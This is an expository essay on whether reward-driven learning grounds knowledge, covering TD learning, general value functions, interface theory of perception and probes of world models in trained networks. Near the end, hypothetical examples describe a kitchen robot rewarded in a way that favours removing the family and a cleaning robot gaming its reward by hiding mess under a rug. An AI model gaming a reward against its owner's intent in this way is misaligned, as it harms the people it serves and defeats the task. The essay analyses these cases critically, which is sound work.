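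The squirrel can start learning before it arrives. Suppose it predicts 10 steps, takes one, and now predicts 7 more. Its new estimate for the starting point is 1 + 7 = 8, which is 2 less than its first. If its *step size*, the fraction of an error it corrects in each update, is 0.5, it changes its first prediction from 10 to 9. This method is called *temporal-difference learning*.

Two groups of settings do different jobs:

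- The *question* consists of the signal, γ and the policy. These determine what the prediction is about, and so what would make it true.
- The *answer* settings include the step size and the features with which the agent describes its observations. These affect how well it learns, but not what would make the prediction true.

The question therefore fixes a prediction's content without appealing to evolutionary history. But this works because someone has written the question down. For a frog's brain signal, an observer would still have to work out which question it answers, and both "Will I catch a fly?" and "Will I catch food?" would be candidates.

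### Truth without a task

Horde is a large collection of small learning programs called *demons*, each of which learns the answer to one question. Sutton and colleagues ran it on a wheeled robot, where one demon predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. The researchers moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held it in the air, and then to a wooden floor. Each move changed the correct answer, and the demon's prediction adapted.

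How long the robot takes to stop does not depend on whether anyone wants it to stop, so the truth of the prediction depends on the environment but not on a task. The policy in the question is a way the robot could behave, and the robot need not be following it. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, a 2026 paper on forecasting when machines will break down, goes further with a definition that requires neither actions nor rewards.

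A robot can learn about one way of behaving while it behaves in another. In one experiment, eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading while the robot spun at random. All eight learned to do this nearly as well as possible within 100,000 time steps, compared with about 25,000 for a single demon that controlled the robot while learning.

This account handles some of Flint's examples well. The map on the doomed ship supports predictions such as "if we sail north, we will see a bay", which are true even if the ship sinks first. A camera's recordings are not predictions, so they count as knowledge only once something uses them to make predictions.

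But an agent cannot use predictions about its observations to distinguish a nut from a perfect imitation. If a plastic nut looked, smelled and tasted real to the squirrel at every stage, all its predictions about the nut would come true. Ring accepts this kind of consequence, since all knowledge is private under the predictive knowledge hypothesis. Facts about ancient Rome are harder to turn into predictions about sensations, and Ring suggests only that this may eventually be possible.

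### Two predictions of an elbow

An agent that makes thousands of predictions needs a way to tell which are good. Kearney and Patrick Pilarski found that the obvious measure, how far a prediction is from what happens, can rank a worse prediction above a better one.

Two learners used data from a robotic arm that a person was controlling to predict the angle of its elbow motor. Both used γ = 0.99, which corresponds to about 2.5 seconds of movement. They had the same question, step size and learning method, and differed only in how they turned observations into features. One learner's predictions rose and fell ahead of the elbow angle, while the other's only followed the current angle. Yet the second learner had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

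Suppose a hawk visits a wood once in 100 seconds and stays for ten. Every second, two squirrels each predict whether the hawk will be there a second later, using a number from 0 to 1.

- The first squirrel gives 1 if it sees the hawk now and 0 if it doesn't. It is wrong by 1 when the hawk is about to arrive and again when it is about to leave, so its total error is 2.
- The second squirrel gives 0.8 whenever the hawk will be there and 0.2 whenever it won't. It is wrong by 0.2 every second, so its total error is 20.

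Only the second squirrel gets any warning. Squaring the errors before adding them gives totals of 2 and 4, so the first squirrel still does better. A logarithmic score would reverse the order because its penalty for being certain and wrong is unlimited, but someone would have to choose that score.

Kearney and Pilarski conclude that accuracy is not sufficient for knowledge. They treat a prediction's accuracy as its truth, and ask whether reliable accuracy could also serve as the justification in justified true belief. The elbow experiment suggests that it could not, since the learner that anticipated nothing was the more reliable one. A perfect prediction would have beaten both learners, so the difficulty is in ranking imperfect predictions, but nearly all of an agent's predictions are imperfect.

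Kearney and Pilarski's second argument is that reliability has to be measured over some set of situations. They adapt it from Alvin Goldman's story of a driver who sees a real barn in a district full of fake ones. The driver can reliably recognise barns in most of the country, but not in that district. They argue that a prediction has a definite accuracy for any given set of states, but nothing in the world makes one set the right one to use.

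Suppose a squirrel's predictions of its distance from the oak are wrong by 1 step in the south of the wood and 9 steps in the north. If we weight the south at 90%, its average error is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 9) = 1.8 steps. If we weight the halves equally, the average is 5 steps. Horde's definition of accuracy also averages over states and actions, but doesn't specify the weights.

This makes the squirrel's overall grade depend on a choice, but its error at any particular place does not depend on that choice, so a definition could again leave out the overall grade. Weighting each place by how often the squirrel goes there would give a single grade, but where it goes depends on what it is trying to do.

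### Judging a prediction by its use

In *What's a good prediction?* (2020), Kearney, Koop and Pilarski examined what happens when other predictions rely on a bad one. They put an agent in a walled pen in the video game Minecraft, where it could see part of an image and feel whether it was touching a wall. It learned to predict whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. It then used this prediction to learn two more, about whether there would be a wall to touch if it turned left or right.

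The researchers compared a version of the first prediction that used features of the image with one that used a single constant feature. With only that feature, the second version could not distinguish one place from another, and it predicted a wall only when the agent was already touching one. It again had the lower error. But when the agent turned away from a wall, the "left" prediction that relied on this version wrongly indicated a wall on the left. The error measure barely reflected this problem, which was obvious when the researchers compared the predictions with the actual walls.

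The measure used in the Minecraft experiment estimates how much a learner could still improve with the features it has. A learner with one useless feature has little room to improve, so it scores well. The result is therefore stronger evidence that agents can misjudge their own accuracy than that accuracy is a poor standard. But an agent that checks its own predictions has only its own observations and cannot look up where the walls are.

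Kearney and colleagues suggest looking at the learning process instead. A learner gives each feature a weight *w*, and their method also adjusts a step size α for each feature, which tends to shrink as the weight settles. They score features by |w|/α. A weight of 2 with a step size of 0.1 scores 20, while a weight of 0.1 with the same step size scores 1. A high score means that the learner relies heavily on a feature and has stopped revising its weight. In the Minecraft pen, this score separated the useful predictions from the useless ones without using any reward. An agent can calculate the score as it learns, which is an advantage, but one simple room is a limited test.

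The experiment also shows that a prediction can be useful for making other predictions rather than for a task. But someone still has to decide which other predictions matter. Magnus's objection to defining a truth's significance by the truths it leads to applies here too.

### Choosing what to predict

Ring lists four requirements for an agent's knowledge. The agent should build it by interacting with the world, be able to revise and extend it, be able to verify it by interacting further, and find it useful. Ring considers usefulness perhaps the most important, because no agent can represent more than a tiny fraction of the world's regularities.

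The squirrel's mushroom count meets the first three requirements. The question "If I walk to the stump, how many mushrooms will I see?" can be posed as a general value function, and the squirrel can check the answer. There are infinitely many questions like this. In a thought experiment, Ring builds twelve layers of predictions, from pixels and touch up to rooms and floor plans. He chooses every prediction by hand, however, and leaves open how an agent could choose them itself.

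Researchers have since developed several methods for this. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019), again including Silver and Singh, used two neural networks. One learns to act and to answer questions, and the other creates the questions. After several rounds of learning, this *meta-gradient* method calculates how a small change to the questions would have affected the agent's performance on its main task, then adjusts the questions to improve that performance. In simple grid worlds, learning to answer these questions was enough to give the agent useful features for its main task, and they worked better than popular questions written by people.

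In *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making* (2021), Kearney, Günther and colleagues let an agent act directly on predictions it had chosen itself. The agent runs a farm and gets a reward of 1 for watering in a drought or for not watering in a monsoon, but it cannot see which season it is. Using only its immediate observations, it did no better than chance. When experts gave it two predictions that tracked the seasons, it chose correctly most of the time. When it found two predictions for itself, it did about as well as with the experts' choices. The farm has only four states, and the researchers had not yet tested the method in more complicated environments.

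A third method is to try questions at random and keep the good ones. In *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test*, Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues (2022) had agents learn to reach randomly chosen places as well as their main goal. The method scores each extra task by how much the main task relies on the features learned from that extra task, and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring tasks. In a maze of four rooms, learning to reach the doorways helped the agent learn its main task faster, but learning to reach the corners slowed it down at first.

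More recent work uses the same standard. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) describes agents that generate and refine questions to suit their main objectives.

With any of these methods, a squirrel that had to find food would learn to predict different things from one that had to avoid hawks, and neither would probably keep predicting the number of mushrooms. The methods therefore reintroduce relevance, which depends on the task. But the task affects only which predictions a squirrel learns, not whether they are true. Ring's fourth requirement can exclude the mushroom count only by referring to what the agent needs.

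### Sutton's OaK architecture

Sutton's current proposal is for agents to set their own questions continually. It is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An *option* is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as following a smell until it fades. Sutton's abstract for a talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, describes five steps, which a squirrel might go through like this:

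1. It constructs a feature, such as the smell of acorns.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making the smell strong.
3. It learns an option that achieves this, such as walking upwind.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts that walking upwind usually leads to an oak.
5. It uses the model to plan, for example when it is hungry.

In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton placed the agent's knowledge in step 4 and described it as "a belief about options", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy as an example of setting problems for oneself. He wants the design to contain nothing specific to any world, so the design itself would name neither a task nor an environment.

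An agent built this way would still have to choose which features to make subtasks for. In Sutton's outline, the agent ranks its features and pursues the highest-ranked, and The Tech describes the agent as creating its subproblems in pursuit of reward. A baby's play suggests that a subproblem need not bring an immediate benefit, but it doesn't show what the agent should base its ranking on.

Nobody has yet shown that OaK works on a large scale. Sutton said that the main obstacle is continual learning, because neural networks that keep learning can forget what they knew or lose the ability to learn new things. In July 2026 he and Khurram Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab as focusing on learning from experience rather than from large datasets.

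## Does training on reward produce true internal information?

An agent built on Sutton's OaK design would check its own predictions, but it would still choose what to learn in order to gain reward. Silver and colleagues expect an agent to acquire a lot of knowledge by pursuing reward. But reward depends on results, and a squirrel whose false belief happens to lead it to food eats as well as one with a true belief. Teleosemantics explains what the world would have to be like for a squirrel's internal states to be true, but not how often evolution or training makes them true. Researchers have looked for evidence of how often this happens in mathematical models of evolution and in trained neural networks.

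### Fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks evolution almost never gives animals an accurate picture of the world. According to his *interface theory of perception*, what we perceive is like a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be far apart on the disk, and the folder is useful partly because it hides this. Hoffman suggests that space, time and physical objects may be useful fictions of the same kind.

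His group's main mathematical argument is a theorem that Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, state and prove. It compares two ways of choosing between sensations:

- The *truth* strategy finds the most probable state of the world behind each sensation, and chooses the sensation whose most probable state has the highest payoff.
- The *fitness-only* strategy considers every state that could be behind a sensation, averages their payoffs according to their probabilities, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

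Here is the paper's numerical example, with a squirrel choosing between two smells:

| | Hazelnut (worth 20) | Acorn (worth 4) | Mushroom (worth 3) | Most probable food | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First smell | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | acorn | 5 |
| Second smell | 3/15 | 3/15 | 9/15 | mushroom | 6.6 |

A squirrel with the truth strategy follows the first smell, because an acorn is worth more than a mushroom, and gets 5 on average. A squirrel with the fitness-only strategy follows the second, which is more likely to come from a hazelnut, and gets 6.6.

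In a single choice, the fitness-only strategy can never do worse on average, because it always takes the option with the highest average payoff. The theorem estimates how often it does strictly better. Suppose an animal has |X| possible sensations, and we consider all possible payoffs and all possible starting probabilities. In a large population, the chance that the fitness-only strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction is at least

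(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

This is 1/3 for 4 sensations, 0.8 for 11 and 0.98 for 101.

The proof assumes that the two strategies' top-ranked sensations are unrelated, which is not always true. If an animal's senses were so sharp that each sensation had only one possible cause, the most probable state would always be the true one. Both strategies would then make the same choices, however many sensations the animal had.

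### What the winner has to know

The fitness-only squirrel needs to know how probable each food is, given each smell. If its probabilities were badly wrong, it could follow the wrong smell. The truth squirrel starts with the same probabilities but ignores all except the largest. The fitness-only squirrel therefore wins by acting on more true information than the truth squirrel. The theorem shows that an animal should not act on its single best guess. Decision theorists would agree, since they use the same calculation as the fitness-only strategy to find the value of information.

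Hoffman's group do not believe that perception works in either of these ways. They think an animal's inferences are about its own representations, which need not resemble the world. The abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), therefore makes the result conditional on perception involving "inference to states of the objective world". But under that assumption the winning strategy also infers states of the world, so its success is not evidence against such inference.

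A defender of Hoffman could say that evolution might do the calculation and leave the squirrel with only a liking for the second smell. This squirrel would do just as well without storing any probabilities, as long as the payoffs stayed the same. But suppose it starts saving food for the winter, and only acorns last, so an acorn is worth 20 and the other foods nothing. The first smell is now worth 9/13 × 20 ≈ 13.8 and the second only 4, so the squirrel's old liking leads it to choose the worse smell.

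Prakash and colleagues respond to a similar worry by pointing out that both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment, so the theorem still applies when payoffs change. This is correct only for a squirrel that recalculates its averages, which requires the probabilities. The squirrel could instead store a separate liking for each goal, but it would need to store more of them as it gained more goals.

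### A frog with several goals

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, consider an animal with many goals but only one way of perceiving. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in brackish water. To lay its eggs, the frog only has to tell good water from bad, so very fresh and very salty pools could feel the same to it. But the frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. A frog that confuses fresh pools with salty ones will often look for food in the wrong place.

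A simpler case shows why more goals favour accuracy. Number four pools from 1, the freshest, to 4, the saltiest. A frog comes across two of them at random and picks one. It has only two sensations, but it knows which one is better for its present goal. The table gives its chance of ending up in a suitable pool:

| Suitable pools | Frog that senses "fresh" (1, 2) or "salty" (3, 4) | Frog that senses "medium" (2, 3) or "extreme" (1, 4) |
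|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 3/6 | 5/6 |
| 1 and 2 | 5/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 and 4 | 5/6 | 3/6 |

If the frog only lays eggs, which need pools 2 and 3, the second way of sensing is better. If it has all three goals equally often, the first is better, averaging 13/18 compared with 11/18 for the second.

Berke and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with a *genetic algorithm*, a program that imitates natural selection. Their agents chose among 11 quantities of a resource, but each quantity looked either red or green to them. In each generation, 1,000 agents made 100 choices each, and those with higher payoffs tended to have more offspring. An offspring saw each quantity in the same colour as its parent did, except that each of the 11 colours had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching.

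After 1,500 generations, the researchers checked whether the most common way of seeing was *veridical*, or accurate. They counted it as veridical if the colours followed the order of the quantities, for example if 1 to 5 looked red and 6 to 11 looked green. Only about 1% of the possible colourings pass this test. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of goals, where each goal gave the 11 quantities different payoffs:

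| Number of goals | Simulations in which accurate perception won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Accurate perception also won more often when the agents' goals differed more. When agents had two goals with nearly identical payoffs, it won about 10% of the time. It won 91% of the time when the payoffs overlapped by half, and every time when they overlapped by a tenth.

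The standard for accuracy here is low, because two colours can carry at most 1 bit about the resource. Agents in the simulation also have some true information built in, since they always know which colour is worth more for their present goal. The simulation also requires each quantity to look the same whatever the agent wants. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether human perception is this rigid. If a frog's senses could change with its goals, it could have a different useful fiction for each one. Berke and colleagues also suggest that interface theory may be right about animals with very few goals, such as dung beetles.

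Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh had considered agents with several goals in 2012. They saw "no principled reason why" more goals should lead to accurate perception, but left the question open until someone had modelled it. Berke and colleagues knew of only two earlier works on interface theory that considered several goals. One was Martínez's 2019 article, *Usefulness drives representations to truth*, whose title states its conclusion.

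### When the environment changes

The other study varied the environment. In a later paper, *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023) describe sparrows that eat worms. Suppose a sparrow senses only how good a patch of ground is, based on the number of worms in it. If the worms evolve to be smaller, the sparrow will still be satisfied with the same number and get too little food. A sparrow that can perceive the worms' size will look for a patch with more worms or bigger ones.

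Their model has two species that can store the same number of bits. The environment contains two resources that rise and fall slightly out of step, and this difference in timing affects their value. One species stores exactly what the resources are worth at the start, while the other roughly tracks their rise and fall. The first species does better for a while, but the second eventually overtakes it. This result depends partly on the model's setup, in which the first species never updates its information. The researchers call the model a sketch.

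Angelucci and colleagues also mention an objection to interface theory that involves only one goal. An animal that needs a certain amount of salt has to know whether it has too much or too little. If both felt equally bad, it could not tell whether to drink water or eat salt. A single reward can therefore require accurate information if different situations call for different actions, which supports Silver and colleagues' view.

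### What reward-trained agents store

Researchers can use probes to test what reward has taught an artificial agent. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) trained agents to explore a virtual room containing objects of various shapes and colours. An agent got a reward of 1 whenever it reached an object it had not yet visited. The researchers then trained a probe to answer questions such as "What shape is the red object?" from the agent's internal activity. The agent did not learn from these questions.

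The table shows how often the probe was right. The first column of figures comes from an agent that could see nothing, and so shows how well the probe could do by guessing:

| Question | Agent that sees nothing | Reward only | Reward and predicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of an object | 4% | 4% | 72% |
| Colour of an object | 10% | 10% | 81% |
| Number of objects of a given colour | 24% | 38% | 57% |

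The agent trained only on reward learned to visit every object, but the probe found no information in the agent's activity about the shape or colour of particular objects. Larger probes did no better. Every object gave the same reward, so the agent may have had no reason to remember what each one looked like.

When the agents were also trained to predict the images they would see next, the probe could usually read both shape and colour. Adding an objective that only required them to tell real future observations from false ones made almost no difference to the probe's results. Both objectives helped the agents collect more reward. Accurate information can therefore help an agent get reward even when training on reward alone doesn't produce it.

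Agents store more when their reward depends on more of the world. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied an agent that learned from reward to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Its value function reflected what a player needs to collect a diamond, how food and water affect health, and that the game contains only a limited amount of reward. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) mentions similar evidence from Wijmans and colleagues, who found what look like maps inside agents trained to navigate.

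### Several rewards, one world model

Training an agent on several rewards can make its information about the environment more complete. Suppose a squirrel gets a reward only for reaching the oak, and each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by 0.9. Any place three steps from the oak then has a value of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If an action leads to one of two such places, the squirrel's values do not reveal which one. If the squirrel also learns to reach a pond that is two steps from one place and five from the other, the places have values of 0.81 and 0.59 for this second goal, so the values distinguish them.

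Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* to extract world models from agents that had learned only values. Their method, *P-learning*, starts with a guess about what each action leads to and adjusts it until it is consistent with the agent's values. They also proved conditions under which only the true model is consistent with those values. If the number of states is finite and actions always have the same results, almost any single reward is enough. If the results depend on chance, the agent generally needs at least as many goals as there are states.

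In a maze of four rooms, the researchers recovered an almost perfect model from agents trained on one goal. They needed agents trained on four goals when wind could blow the agent off course, and on 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, which has infinitely many possible states, agents that had learned to reach four positions still contained an accurate model. The researchers trained new policies entirely inside that model, and these reached particular rotation speeds almost perfectly, although the original agents had only had goals about position.

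In MountainCar, another simulated environment, agents trained on positions and agents trained on speeds contained nearly the same model. This is good evidence that agents with different tasks can acquire the same information. Richens and colleagues prove a similar result using an agent's choices instead of its values.

But P-learning is a separate program that knows the rewards and does a lot of computation of its own. A reader with that program can use the model, but this does not show that the agent can use it to pursue a new goal. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) tested use more directly in two networks that simulate the video games Pong and Breakout. Probes could read the state of the game from the networks' internal activity, and changing that activity confirmed that the networks used this information. However, these networks had learned by predicting what happens next, not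 by pursuing reward.

### A map of Manhattan

Researchers have studied some sequence-predicting networks in even more detail. These networks are not trained on reward either, but they are trained on a single task, so they too might learn only what that task requires. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next direction in taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". Some networks learned from the shortest routes between places and others from routes that wandered at random.

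On new trips, 97% of the shortest-route network's routes were the shortest possible, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time. The researchers then tested whether each network had a coherent map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, the same continuations should be legal after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored only 0.10 on this test, and the random-route network scored 0.50. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the random-route network's directions contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

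They also forced the taxis to take detours. When they replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Replacing half the turns reduced it to zero. The random-route network still gave valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then found that the random-route network had a highly accurate internal map after all. They could read 99.6% of intersections from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they edited its activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network chose the right move from there. Edits that used random intersections worked only 8% of the time.

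The network makes mistakes because it sometimes loses track of which intersection the taxi is at. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the right intersection is weak, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. This tends to happen on long trips when the taxi is still far from its destination, a situation the network rarely met in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the right intersection, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. A network with true information can therefore behave as if that information were false, because it uses the information unreliably.

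The shortest-route network did much worse. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of its intersections with the same accuracy. Vafa and colleagues' figure of 91% is much higher partly because it is a share of moments during trips, so busy intersections count for more.

### Kepler or Newton?

Accurate predictions may not show what a network has learned about the world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the positions of planets, and it did this well even for solar systems it had not seen. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, because he had discovered that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton's later theory of gravity explains the ellipses and gives the force on each planet.

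To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's theory, Vafa and colleagues gave it a few examples of forces and had it predict others. A network that already represented gravity should have needed few examples. But this network's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of solar systems. They prefer this kind of test to an ordinary probe, which may find information that the network does not use.

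Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the network's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it started with no information about which positions were close together and never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. A network that could use a long series of past positions then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. One that could use only the most recent positions came to represent Newton's forces.

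Both networks had learned something true about orbits, but only the second had information about forces. The task was the same for both, so the difference in design determined what each one learned.

### Variety or quantity?

The frog simulations and P-learning suggest that agents acquire more accurate information when they have more varied goals. The taxi networks suggest that varied experience has a similar effect, but the random-route network also learned from about 30 times as many trips as the shortest-route network, which could explain the difference. A third network makes that explanation less likely. It was as large as the random-route network and learned from slight variations on the shortest routes, with about ten times as many trips as the shortest-route network, but Beckmann and colleagues could still read only 17.1% of its intersections. All three networks had the same task,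 predicting the next direction, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of varying the task.

The evidence about reward itself is weaker. Berke and colleagues varied the number of goals directly, but their agents could see only two colours. Letcher and colleagues did the same with trained agents, but only in small simulated environments. Comparing the agents in the virtual room with those in Crafter can't isolate the effect of reward, because they differed in too many ways.

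Agents trained on varied goals also show little sign of learning facts that affect none of those goals. The Reacher agents had no goals about speed, but they needed accurate information about the arm's speed to reach their goal positions, because speed affects where the arm will be next. The shapes in the virtual room made no difference to the reward, and the agent trained only on reward apparently did not remember them.

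## What does this mean for grounding knowledge in reward?

Glukhov concludes that a single reward is not enough to account for knowledge, because knowledge depends on a function and an environment. Much of this premise is correct. Relevance depends on both, and what an agent's information is about may depend on a function. But the conclusion does not follow, because a reward in an environment already specifies a function and an environment.

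The squirrel's reward and the wood it lives in together determine which information would help it get more reward. This includes the location of a nut but not the number of mushrooms on a stump. Nobody has to write a second objective for remembering nuts.

Glukhov's conclusion relies on using "specialised problem formulation" broadly enough to include the squirrel's hunger in its own wood. Silver and colleagues could agree that knowledge depends on a problem formulation in that sense. They deny that an agent needs a separate objective for each ability, and Glukhov's premises don't show that it does.

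### One reward, many kinds of knowledge

Silver and colleagues expect knowledge to vary with an agent's circumstances even when its reward stays the same. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions, so some of its knowledge must be innate. But a human could be born in the Arctic and need to know about polar bears and building with ice, or in Africa and need to know about lions and building with mud. Later events, such as going blind or taking up farming, would change what that person needed to know.

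An agent with limited memory can't be born with all of this. If there were 1,000 possible lives, each requiring 1,000 facts that the others do not, an agent would need room for a million facts to be born ready for any of those lives. An agent with room for only 5,000 would have to find out which life it is living and learn the facts for that one. Its reward, perhaps for staying fed, could be the same in all 1,000 lives.

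What an agent needs to know can also change from moment to moment. Silver and colleagues point out that how bad it is to misclassify a crocodile depends on whether the agent is walking or swimming. Suppose fleeing always works and loses the agent 1 point of reward, while ignoring a crocodile loses it 100 points in the water and 5 on the bank. A swimmer should then flee from what looks like a floating log if the chance that it is a crocodile is above 1/100, but a walker should flee only if the chance is above 1/5. As Glukhov says, the accuracy an agent needs is a matter of degree and depends on its circumstances, but here the same reward function determines it in both places.

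Silver and colleagues also claim that many different rewards would produce similar abilities in a rich enough environment. For example, an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools, and eventually build a company to collect as many as possible. If they are right, knowledge depends less on the choice of reward than one might expect. But agents with similar abilities need not have the same information, since the pebble collector would learn about tides and the squirrel about nuts. The claim is also a conjecture, and the best evidence that different rewards lead to the same accurate information comes from small simulated environments.

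### What the designer has to supply

Another part of Glukhov's objection, about who writes the reward, is harder to answer. Someone has to forbid the kitchen robot from getting rid of the family. Glukhov grants that the designer could put this rule into the reward, but objects that this takes an intelligent human, who has to check the rule again whenever the family gets a parakeet or has a baby.

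Such rules are easy to get wrong. Suppose the robot gets 8 points a day for the kitchen's cleanliness with the family there and 10 without them, and the designer adds a single penalty of 1,000 for removing them. Over 100 days, the robot gets 800 points if it leaves them alone and 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 if it removes them. Over 1,000 days, the totals are 8,000 and 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000, so it does better by removing them. A penalty of 3 for each day without the family would work for any length of time, but it would also give the robot a reason to stop them going on holiday.

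Whether adding such penalties concedes Glukhov's point depends on what they specify. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could produce any behaviour, such as identifying objects correctly, by rewarding it. They intend their hypothesis to make the much stronger claim that abilities arise as a by-product of pursuing ordinary goals. A penalty for injuring the parakeet fits the hypothesis because it specifies what matters, but the robot still has to learn what a parakeet looks like and where it sleeps to avoid the penalty. A reward for correctly naming the parakeet would concede the point. There are also cases in between. If the designer had to write a separate penalty for every object in the house and every way of damaging it, the reward would contain much of what the robot was supposed to learn.

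Glukhov is more convincing when he says that the robot must know some things before it acts. It can't be left to learn by trial and error that it must not kill people. Silver and colleagues agree that innate knowledge cannot come from an agent's own experience, and say that animals get it through evolution and artificial agents "by design". They could still explain the gazelle's innate knowledge by reward, because they treat reproductive success as one possible reward, although Glukhov denies that evolution has any such objective. In the robot's case, the reward explains why it needs the knowledge, but the designer has to provide it. So a robot can't get all the knowledge it needs by pursuing reward, but that doesn't show that knowledge needs a separate objective.

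The same is true of the balance between innate and learned knowledge, which Glukhov says an agent generally cannot set for itself. Suppose a squirrel that relies on innate habits finds 6 nuts a day. A squirrel that learns finds 2 a day for ten days and 9 a day after that, until the wood changes and it has to start again. The learner does better if the wood changes every 100 days, averaging 8.3 nuts a day, but worse if it changes every 12 days, averaging 3.2. Counting nuts is enough to tell which squirrel does better in each case, but a young squirrel can't know how often its wood will change. Evolution or a designer has to set the balance, and could use the squirrel's own reward to do it.

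Glukhov also argues that costs and benefits have no common unit. In the AIhub interview, Sutton responded to a similar worry by saying that people are good at trading off goals that seem incomparable, such as home life and work. That shows that agents can make trade-offs, but not that any particular exchange rate is correct. If a robot breaks more plates when it works faster, its owner has to decide how many minutes a plate is worth before a single reward can include that exchange rate. If plates are cheap, the robot may not need to know which ones are cracked.

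Results from game-playing and mathematics programs count against one of Glukhov's stronger claims. He distinguished optimisation from invention, and held that no agent trained on a single reward could invent something like block codes, which add a short summary to each block of data so that a computer can repair errors. Silver and Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaZero discovered fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go. They also describe how AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

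### When the reward is not the intended task

If reward determines relevance, then relevance depends on the reward the agent actually receives, which may not match the task its designer had in mind. In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) mention a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it.

Suppose such a robot gets 10 points when the floor looks clean. It loses 1 point for the effort of sweeping the mess under a rug, or 3 for taking it to the bin. A robot that knows only where the bin is gets 7 points, and one that also knows where the rug is gets 9. Knowing where the rug is therefore adds 2 points, and once the robot knows this, knowing where the bin is adds nothing. But the owner wants the mess gone, so only the bin's location is useful to the owner.

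If knowledge is defined as true and relevant information, then what the robot knows therefore depends on whether relevance is judged by the reward or by the owner's task. This is a reason to leave relevance out of the definition. The robot knows where the rug is in either case, and an owner trying to find out what it knows would want to be told that.

### Rewards from results

Silver and Sutton now put more emphasis on where rewards come from. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. For example, an expert might approve a cake recipe that nobody has baked. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and prefer *grounded* rewards, which depend on what actually happens, such as whether the person who eats the cake enjoys it.

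This difference affects the truth of what an agent learns as well as its relevance. If the expert wrongly believes that a cake needs a cup of salt, an agent rewarded by the expert will learn to include the salt. An agent rewarded by the people who eat the cake can discover the mistake. Silver and Sutton add that an agent trained to imitate human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and could correct that error only by testing its assumptions against the world.

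They also concede that a single reward does not "on the surface" seem to suit a general-purpose assistant, which has to pursue whatever its users want. They propose a reward that adapts, with a neural network choosing and combining measurements to suit the user's goal. It could use heart rate and sleep for "improve my fitness", or exam results for "help me learn Spanish". The user's satisfaction would then guide corrections to the combination.

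Suppose a fitness assistant starts with a reward of 1 point per 1,000 steps a day:

| | Steps a day | Hours of sleep | First reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10,000 | 7 | 10 | 10 + 21 = 31 |
| Plan B | 15,000 | 5 | 15 | 15 + 15 = 30 |

The assistant at first prefers plan B, which leaves the user exhausted and dissatisfied. The network responds by adding 3 points per hour of sleep to the reward, and the assistant switches to plan A. It now has a reason to learn how exercise affects sleep, which was irrelevant under the first reward.

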